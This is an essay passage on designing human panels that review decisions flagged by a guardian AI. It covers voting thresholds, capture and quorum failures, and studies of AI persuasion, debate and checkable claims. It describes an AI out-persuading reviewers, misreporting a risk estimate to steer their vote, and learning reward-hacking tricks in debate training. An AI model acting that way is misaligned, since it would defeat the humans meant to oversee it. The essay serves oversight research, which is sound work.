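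In these experiments, people share a goal and know how reliable everyone's clues are. But a virologist doesn't know how often an auditor is wrong about mutations, and may never consider whether their own vote will be decisive. The risk of strategic voting is therefore a fairly weak argument against requiring unanimity. The error rates are a stronger argument, because even reviewers who vote honestly would rarely all agree.

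#### When all nine agree to allow

Unanimous votes also warrant caution because the members may all be making the same mistake. In Li and Hai's model, overwhelming approval should count for less than a divided vote if members err together more on bad proposals than on good ones.

Capture can have the same effect. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, analyzes a rule in the Talmud for the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 or 71 judges that tried capital cases. A majority of one was enough to acquit and a majority of two to convict, but if every judge voted to convict, the defendant went free. Dewan argues that a ruler who has captured the court can produce a unanimous conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A single dissent shows that the judges were free to disagree, which makes the other votes more credible.

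The vaccine panel would be under pressure to allow the release, so nine votes to allow would be the suspicious result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the government controls the whole panel, and that otherwise the reviewers judge independently at the rates used above. The odds of a catastrophe start at 1 to 10. Eight votes to allow and one to block would reduce them to about 1 to 84,000. Nine votes to allow would reduce them only to 1 to 50, because a unanimous vote is rare among independent reviewers but certain if the government controls the panel. With a missed catastrophe 100 times as bad as a mistaken block, the release should go ahead after the eight-to-one vote but not after the unanimous one.

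Few governments would accept such a rule, and a clever government could evade it by telling one reviewer to dissent. Dal Bó's buyer, who bribes six of the nine reviewers, would never trigger it. Dewan accepts that the rule doesn't help when a captor works through a standing majority, as in a packed constitutional court. It would also penalize honest agreement, because with these figures an honest panel would vote nine to nothing for about 4% of sound decisions, and more often if some of the AI's flags were obviously silly. A unanimous vote to release an irreversible vaccine is a good reason to ask each reviewer privately whether anyone has approached her, but not to overturn the verdict.

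### The default decides whom a supermajority protects

The effect of requiring seven of nine reviewers to agree depends on whether their votes are needed to block the government's order or to permit it. If seven must vote to block the order, three captured reviewers can protect it by refusing to join the others, whereas the same three could stop it if seven votes were needed to permit it. A group large enough to keep the default outcome in place is called a *blocking minority*, even when the default is to proceed and the group is preventing a block.

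| Rule for nine reviewers | Default outcome | Votes that can push a decision through | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven to block | Proceeds | 3 | 7 |
| Five to block | Proceeds | 5 | 5 |
| Six to permit | Blocked | 6 | 4 |
| Seven to permit | Blocked | 7 | 3 |

If a panel of n members needs m votes to depart from the default, any n − m + 1 members can preserve it. A statute that requires "a two-thirds majority" without stating the default therefore leaves unclear whom the rule protects.

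If all reviewers are honest and vote, requiring six votes to permit is equivalent to letting four votes block. In the first table, with a missed catastrophe counted as 100, that rule gives a loss of 30, compared with 29 for requiring five votes to block. When reviewers err together, its loss is 121 instead of 160. The government also has to win over six reviewers instead of five. For the vaccine order, requiring six votes to permit therefore adds protection against capture with almost no added loss from errors, and it seems the best choice if a missed catastrophe should count for anywhere near 100.

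The drawback is that four reviewers can now stop a sound decision, and a rival manufacturer or a hostile foreign government might find four easier to influence than five. If permission required seven votes, the government would need seven reviewers, but its opponents would need only three. Honest reviewers would then block more than half of all sound decisions, which is too many for most purposes.

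Blocking is a sensible default for the vaccine because only the release is irreversible. But if the AI flags an order to evacuate a city before a flood, waiting may be the irreversible choice, so the order should proceed unless the panel stops it. The rules should specify before any flag which kinds of decision wait for the panel and which proceed, because in a crisis the government will describe delay as the greater danger.

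### Empty seats

The figures so far assume that all nine reviewers vote. If two are missing and blocking still takes five votes, each absence has the same effect as a vote to let the decision proceed. Seven independent reviewers would block 85% of catastrophic decisions instead of 98%, and the total cost would rise from 29 to 151, well above the cost of an AI veto.

If instead the decision is blocked unless five reviewers vote to permit it, the cost with seven reviewers is only 40. Each empty seat now counts as a vote to block. The two rules give the same result when everyone votes, but can give different results when someone doesn't, because their defaults differ.

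A smaller panel should need fewer votes to block. At a cost ratio of 100 and odds of 1 to 10, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Reviewers present | Best number of votes to block | Catastrophic decisions blocked | Sound decisions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 98% | 10% | 29 |
| 7 | 3 | 99.5% | 35% | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 99.3% | 47% | 54 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.2% | 66% | 74 |

Even three reviewers are better than none if the rules adjust to their number. On accuracy alone, then, a quorum of seven is reasonable and five is tolerable.

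But a minority can exploit a quorum by staying away. Suppose a panel of nine has a quorum of seven, needs five votes to block a release, and lets the release proceed by default. Six reviewers want to block the vaccine and three want to release it. If the three attend, they lose. If they stay at home, only six reviewers are present, the panel can't vote, and the release goes ahead. Lowering the quorum to five would defeat this boycott, but if the rules counted only the votes of those present, three people could then decide for nine, and a government could schedule the hearing for a night when three reviewers who agreed with it could attend and most of the others could not.

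A simpler solution is to count votes as a share of all nine seats and drop the separate quorum. If a release needs six votes, an absent reviewer has the same effect as one who votes to block, so nobody gains by staying away. The same is true of abstaining, so an undecided reviewer who abstains supports the default.

#### The WTO's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body shows how one government can disable a tribunal by blocking appointments. It had seven seats, and three judges heard each appeal. Under the WTO's rules, vacancies were to be filled as they arose, but each appointment needed a consensus of the member governments, so any government could veto it. From 2017 the United States vetoed every appointment, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers, treated their own rulings as binding precedent and missed their 90-day deadline.

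Membership fell as terms expired. In December 2019 it dropped from three to one, too few to hear a new appeal, and the last member's term ended on November 30, 2020. By mid-2025 the United States had turned down more than 80 proposals to start filling the seats.

The vacancies on the Appellate Body let losing governments block rulings. When a government loses a case before a WTO panel, the ruling takes effect by default unless every member government agrees to reject it or one of the parties appeals. The rules' designers chose this default so that the loser could not veto the result. But an appeal suspends the ruling until the Appellate Body decides, which it cannot do without members. In December 2022, for example, Indonesia appealed after losing a case brought by the European Union over its restrictions on nickel exports, which left the ruling suspended. The designers' protection against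 vetoes failed because it did not extend to appointments.

Since 2020, the EU, China and a growing number of other WTO members have agreed to take their appeals to a standing pool of arbitrators. This works among governments that have joined, but it can't bind one that prefers to appeal to the empty tribunal. A vaccine panel could not rely on such a voluntary substitute, because the government under review would have to consent.

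#### The US privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether American counterterrorism programs respect people's rights, lost its quorum through dismissals. It has five seats and needs at least three active members, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group. In early 2025 President Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, so one member remained. The Record reports that the board could no longer open or close a project, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

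On May 21, 2025, a federal judge ordered the government to let LeBlanc and Felten return. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that order while it considered whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove board members. In October the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

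That ruling came on June 29, 2026. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal, overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, and held that presidents can remove at will the members of commissions that exercise executive power. Lisa Cook's case, decided the same day, may limit the ruling's reach. The privacy board's case still appears to be open. On November 13, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members.

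Nearly two years of litigation have not reversed the dismissals, and even a victory might come too late to restore a quorum. Under the judge's order, Felten could have served only until January 29, 2026, while LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028. If nobody else has joined the board, LeBlanc's return would give it at most two members, one short of a quorum.

The same thing can happen to other bodies. In July 2026 Trump removed the remaining leaders of a federal election commission. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* that staff could continue daily operations, but that the vacancies could affect decisions about voting technology and standards. Routine work can continue without a board much more easily than decisions can, and a panel that exists only to vote on flagged decisions would have no routine work.

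In both the trade and privacy cases, the government that prevented a verdict benefited from not having one. Surveillance programs carry on when nobody can open a new investigation, and a trade restriction stays in place while an appeal is pending. If the vaccine goes ahead whenever the panel can't vote, the government has the same reason to empty the panel. If the vaccine stays blocked until the panel can vote, the government needs a working panel to get what it wants and will probably fill the seats quickly.

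### Keeping the panel able to vote

Blocking by default removes the government's incentive to empty the panel, but it gives that incentive to anyone who wants to stop the release. It also doesn't help the people who die while a sound decision waits. The panel therefore needs ways to keep its seats full and to limit how long a case can last.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
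|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates who attend from the start | Illness, resignations and small boycotts leaving seats empty | The government pressures or dismisses everyone | More people who know the secret |
| Automatic appointment | An appointing body refusing to fill a seat | The list of candidates runs out | Less control over who serves |
| A pause that lapses | Reviewers stalling a sound decision | The government waits until time runs out | Dangerous decisions can proceed without a verdict |
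| A pause that renews | The government stalling or emptying the panel | Opponents keep the panel from voting | Sound decisions can wait indefinitely |

A few alternates protect a panel well against occasional dropouts. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of dropping out during a case, all nine will remain at the end only 39% of the time. With three alternates, at least nine of the twelve will remain 97% of the time. The alternates have to hear all the evidence and record their own private judgments, or the panel would need to start again whenever one stepped in. Absences may not be independent, though. In an epidemic, twelve people who have spent a week in the same room could all fall ill, which is a reason to have the alternates follow the hearings from somewhere else.

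Automatic appointment would have prevented the WTO's problem. If a seat is still empty after a fixed period, such as 48 hours during a case, a draw from the existing list fills it without anyone's consent. In the design described earlier, a third of the candidates leave every two years, so a legislature that couldn't agree on new names would run out of candidates after six years, and its three seats would then stay empty. Candidates should therefore remain on the list until somebody replaces them. The privacy board's version of this rule is weaker because a member whose term has ended can stay until a successor arrives, but for no more than a year. A president can therefore still leave the seat empty by nominating nobody.

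None of this protects a panel if the government can dismiss the whole pool of reviewers. *Slaughter* might allow an American president to do that if the panel counts as exercising executive power. The last safeguard is then the default outcome: if the vaccine stays blocked until six reviewers vote to permit it, dismissing everyone won't unblock it unless the government also replaces them or ignores the rule.

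The hardest choice is how long the pause should last, because any deadline helps whoever benefits from what happens when it passes. If the pause lapses after two weeks, the government can deliver its laboratory records on the thirteenth day, leaving reviewers little time to read them. Automatic renewal would let a reviewer who opposes the vaccine prolong the pause by repeatedly requesting another test. If those requests extend it from two weeks to four, infections that double every week will have grown sixteenfold since the flag.

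The WTO's experience also shows that a deadline isn't binding unless missing it has consequences. The Appellate Body's judges kept missing theirs, and no rule set out what should happen when they did, so the United States could use the delays as a grievance against the whole institution.

One way to make stalling less useful is to have separate rules for a panel that votes and a panel that can't. For the vaccine order, all available reviewers would have to vote by the fourteenth day on the evidence they had. If fewer than six voted to permit the release, it would stay blocked, and the government could return to the same nine people with new evidence. If too few reviewers were available to reach six votes, the pause would renew for three days at a time while alternates or newly drawn members filled the empty seats. The government then couldn't get the release through by emptying seats, and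 opponents could delay it only by days.

If the government can undo a decision, such as closing the airports, the pause could lapse instead when the panel hasn't voted. A mistaken closure does limited harm before someone reverses it, and a government shouldn't lose the power to act because nine reviewers failed to meet. Somebody must still classify each decision as reversible or not. The government will tend to call its orders reversible, and the AI that flagged them will tend to call them irreversible. The reviewers could settle this by a simple majority on the first day, with the stricter rule applying until they do.

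## What can a panel add when the AI knows far more than its members?

The procedures described so far depend on reviewers being able to recognize at least some of the AI's mistakes. An AI that understood viruses far better than any virologist might make only mistakes that none of the nine reviewers could recognize, and it would then be hard to say why their votes should count.

### The competence objection

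A less accurate panel can still correct a more accurate AI if it errs on different cases. The AI's greater accuracy is therefore not enough to support the common objection that the panel should stand aside. That objection requires that the AI's flags be right more often than not, and that the panel be no better than chance at telling the right flags from the wrong ones. If both are true, overruling the AI lowers accuracy on average, and upholding its flags adds nothing.

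If 95 of the AI's 100 flags are right, a panel that upholds them all is right 95 times. A panel that rejects one flag in five, without being able to tell which are wrong, upholds 76 of the right flags and rejects 1 of the wrong ones, so it is right only 77 times.

The first premise requires more than great knowledge. The AI in the running example judges 99% of decisions correctly, but only about 9% of its flags are right. For 95% of its flags to be right, it could flag only about one in 19,000 sound decisions. We also couldn't confirm that an AI had such a record. Its success in mathematics would be weak evidence, because a computer can check a proof but not a forecast about a vaccine that nobody released.

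The second premise fails if reviewers have evidence that the AI lacks, even weak evidence. Suppose that each of the nine has a separate source, such as a laboratory whose results the AI never saw, and would uphold 70% of right flags and 30% of wrong ones on that basis alone. If their errors are unrelated, the results for 100 flags are as follows:

| Panel | Right flags upheld (of 95) | Wrong flags rejected (of 5) | Correct verdicts |
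|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Rejects one flag in five at random | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Separate evidence, five votes to overrule | 85.6 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Separate evidence, seven votes to overrule | 94.6 | 2.3 | 97 |

If a simple majority decides, these well-informed reviewers do worse than the AI alone. The odds that the flag is correct start at 19 to 1, and each vote to reject beyond the number of votes to uphold divides them by 7/3. A 6 to 3 rejection divides the odds by about 13, so the flag is still more likely right than wrong. A 7 to 2 rejection divides them by about 69, which is enough to overturn it. So the panel should need more votes to overrule an AI with a better record.

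If all nine reviewers have the same single clue, their votes together shift the odds by a factor of only 7/3, so they should never overrule this AI. High stakes also favor deferring to the AI. If a missed catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a mistaken block, reviewers with separate evidence need to shift the odds by a factor of 1,900 to overrule it. Only a unanimous rejection is strong enough, at about 2,050, and the reviewers would unanimously reject only 4% of wrong flags. The objection is very nearly correct for factual disputes when the AI is this reliable and the stakes are this high.

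The case for deferring to the AI is much weaker when the dispute is about values. Suppose everyone agrees that the vaccine has a 2% chance of starting a disease that would kill a million people, and that waiting will kill 40,000. Releasing it would cause 20,000 deaths on average, half as many as waiting. The AI may still flag the release because it treats a death from a disease the government created as three times as bad as a death from one it failed to stop. Anyone who puts that ratio below two would release the vaccine. Knowing more virology won't settle what the ratio should be, and it isn't clear what being "right more often" about it would mean.

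Saying that the AI knows far more than the panel could mean that it can predict what people would conclude if they knew more and thought longer. An early proposal for a superintelligence relied on this idea, and the proposal's inventor considered adding a human check.

### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He worried that such an AI might work as designed and still do harm, so he suggested that the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge". This tolerant and broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion.

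Yudkowsky let the judge refuse the outcome but not adjust it, because he thought adjusting it would amount to taking over the world: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He didn't trust the programmers, himself included, to do better than the process they had built. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for the AI to respect, he would get at least three wrong. A refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before.

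Repeated refusals can become a way of steering the outcome, so Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three tries. Picking one of n outcomes takes log₂ n bits of information. Three tries therefore give the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, while someone who picks a favorite from sixteen futures has 4 bits. A panel also steers the outcome if it keeps rejecting versions of an order until the government submits the one the panel wants.

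Yudkowsky's main worry was that the judge would reject a good future because it was shocking. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought something about a much better future was bound to horrify us too, and asked whether the past should have a veto over it. He also feared that judges would be tempted to meddle, and called the role "nontrivial to set up safely". He left open whether a sound theory of safe AI would require a judge.

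The Last Judge has an advantage over the vaccine panel, because seeing that an outcome is horrible may take much less expertise than finding the flaw in a plan. But the judge sees only the AI's prediction of the outcome. An AI that knew the judge's tastes could also choose a future that barely passes.

If the vaccine panel blocks the release, 40,000 people die, so refusal isn't a safe option. The panel also can't restrain the AI without letting the government go ahead, because rejecting the AI's flag releases the vaccine. Yudkowsky's argument for a bare veto holds only where doing nothing is tolerable.

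#### What the critics add

A later forum post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that adding such a check does not make it less urgent to decide what goal to give the AI. The off switch might fail to trigger, and if the team launched the AI only because it trusted the switch, the switch would have helped cause the disaster. Reckless people who are sure of their goal might remove the switch, and even careful people might disable it after it had stopped several launches, reasoning that it was probably faulty and that a rival was about to launch something worse.

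The post also argues that a check can work as designed and still fail. In one version, the judge is a computed, wiser version of a person. If the method for computing this judge rests on the same mistaken assumption as the AI's goal, the judge may approve a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky described an ordinary human judge, so this argument doesn't directly refute him. But human reviewers who learned their biology from the guardian AI would have a similar problem.

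The post doesn't oppose such checks. It compares them to a seatbelt, which is dangerous only if the driver thinks it protects against everything. The comparison seems right for a guardian AI, because the panel votes on individual decisions and never on what the AI counts as a catastrophe. If that definition is wrong, the panel will review the wrong cases, however well it votes.

### How easily an AI could persuade the reviewers

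An AI that knows more than its reviewers may also be better at convincing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated their agreement with a British policy position, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

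The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Listeners were very poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

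The effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That fading does little to protect a panel that votes within two weeks on something irreversible. Limits on length and speed are more useful, though they only reduce the AI's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence that people don't notice. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

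The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies haven't appeared outside them. But a panel's members have to hear the argument and take it seriously, and AI was most persuasive under those conditions.

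The warning brief considered earlier lowered L, the factor by which upholding a flag raises the odds that it is right, from 9 to about 4. The open conversation shifted attitudes more than the brief did, by 0.36 standard deviations. If a conversation with the AI moved every reviewer that far toward upholding its flags, L would be about 3 by the same calculation. With the covert shift of 0.034 standard deviations, L would be about 8. Reviewers' everyday use of an AI that covertly inserts its opinions therefore seems a smaller threat than a live briefing before the vote, though the covert shift was measured over eight weeks on one policy, which doesn't show what years of use would do.

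#### Whether warnings help

Telling reviewers that the AI wants to persuade them takes little effort, but studies of such warnings have had mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced its estimated persuasive effect on all 60 policy issues, while only labeling it as an AI did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning gave some protection in two studies with 3,208 people. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, announcing that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

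Removing the AI's instruction to persuade did not make it less persuasive either. An AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments lowered conspiracy beliefs by about 12 points, as much as one told to persuade. A guardian AI told to "just report the facts" could therefore be as influential as an advocate.

A warning that makes reviewers resist everything doesn't help either, because they will reject more correct flags along with the incorrect ones. Restricting what the AI may say is better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that instructing it to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. This instruction helps when the AI would otherwise lie when told to, but not when it is mistaken.

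### A second AI to argue the other side

If reviewers can't find the flaws in the AI's case, another AI might. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using people without expertise in the topics, which included "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each.

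| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for one answer, right or wrong | 51% | 49% |
| Two AIs debate, one person judges | 41% | 58% |
| Two AIs debate, a group votes | 43% | 63% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The table's first row resembles a panel that hears only the guardian AI, although a good guardian would argue for the wrong answer less than half the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. Answers that people gave with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

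These gains are real but small compared with what a panel would need to overrule an accurate AI. If a group judges correct and incorrect flags equally well, and is right 65% of the time, its rejection of a flag divides the odds that the flag is correct by about 1.9. When 95% of the AI's flags are correct, those odds start at 19 to 1, so a rejection would have to divide them by more than 19 to make the flag more likely wrong than right.

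Experiments with AI judges suggest when a second AI is worth having. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic could agree or disagree with another model's answer to a programming or logic problem. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims rather than trust them. One critique helped as much as a full exchange, so a panel short of time could skip the rebuttals.

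The format of the AIs' exchange may matter when reviewers know far less than the AIs. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did about 6% better when two AIs narrowed down their disagreement step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3% better with a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that rebuttals partly made up for a weak judge, but that an AI that argued unopposed during training learned tricks, such as announcing that "the judge is convinced".

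The second AI may share the first one's mistake, even if it comes from another company. The risk is greatest with a copy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated verdicts from the same model had error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Assigning the critic the opposite side ensures that it argues back, but its argument may be weak. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. This favors the true side when both AIs believe it, but if both are wrong about the vaccine, the false side will be argued more persuasively.

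Even a perfect opponent can't help if reviewers misjudge the decisive point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a form of debate that one side can win only with an argument that survives a certain fraction of human errors, ε. A commenter asks how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. I see no good reply for the vaccine, because nobody can yet check claims about how an untried virus will behave in people. This seems to me the most serious problem with debate, since more capable debaters don't solve it.

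### Claims that people or simple tools can check

Another reply is to have reviewers ignore any claim they can't check. They wouldn't need to follow the AI's whole argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can safely accept a claim after a series of small checks, without knowing how the AI arrived at it. Their example is a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however the AI defends it.

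The panel could check the AI's laboratory data by having an outside laboratory retest a random sample. Suppose the AI reports genetic sequences for all 60 lines of the vaccine virus and has misreported 6. If the laboratory sequences 20 of the lines, the chance that it misses all 6 errors is C(54,20)/C(60,20), or about 8%. If it sequences 30, the chance is about 1%.

More checks also reject more true claims. If the laboratory makes a mistake on 1% of lines, and one mismatch is enough to reject the report, an accurate report fails 18% of the time after 20 checks (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 26% after 30. If the AI has misreported only one line, even 20 checks will find it only a third of the time.

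Software can sometimes do the checking. A proof assistant can confirm a mathematical proof that no reviewer understands, although someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the AI said it means.

However, the most important claims may not be checkable. Zhang and colleagues' method covers only claims with a definite answer, and every check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. The claim "This virus will become more dangerous as it spreads" can't be broken down into such checks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI for safety research, warns that some AI arguments may be beyond human evaluation. It also predicts that AI mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

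A rule that every flag must pass a check would therefore reject the warnings for which a more knowledgeable AI is most useful. If a third of the 95 correct flags rested on arguments that nobody could check, the panel would reject about 32 correct flags to stop at most 5 wrong ones. It would do better to treat a failed check as a reason to distrust a flag than to require every flag to pass.

### Leaving only values to the panel

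The remaining reply is to leave the facts to the AI, which would estimate what will happen, while the panel would decide how to weigh the outcomes and whether the government has the right to impose such a risk. Nine people chosen by a fair procedure have a claim to settle these questions even if the AI is cleverer than they are.

Whoever supplies the facts can often determine the verdict. In the earlier example, where a new disease would kill a million people and waiting would kill 40,000, reviewers who count all deaths equally should block the release if the risk of a new disease is above 4%. They could agree on that limit before seeing the AI's estimate, so that the estimate couldn't influence their values. But an AI trying to stop the vaccine could still report a risk of 5% instead of 2%, and the reviewers would block the release by applying their own principles to a false number.

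AI can sway people's value judgments too. In the persuasion studies, it shifted people's answers to policy questions that depended partly on what they care about. A panel that decides only questions of value would therefore still need private votes and limits on what the AI may say. It would also need someone other than the AI to check the estimate. For the vaccine, a separate group of virologists could do this, with the power to reject the 5% but no vote on the release, though the competence objection would then apply to them.
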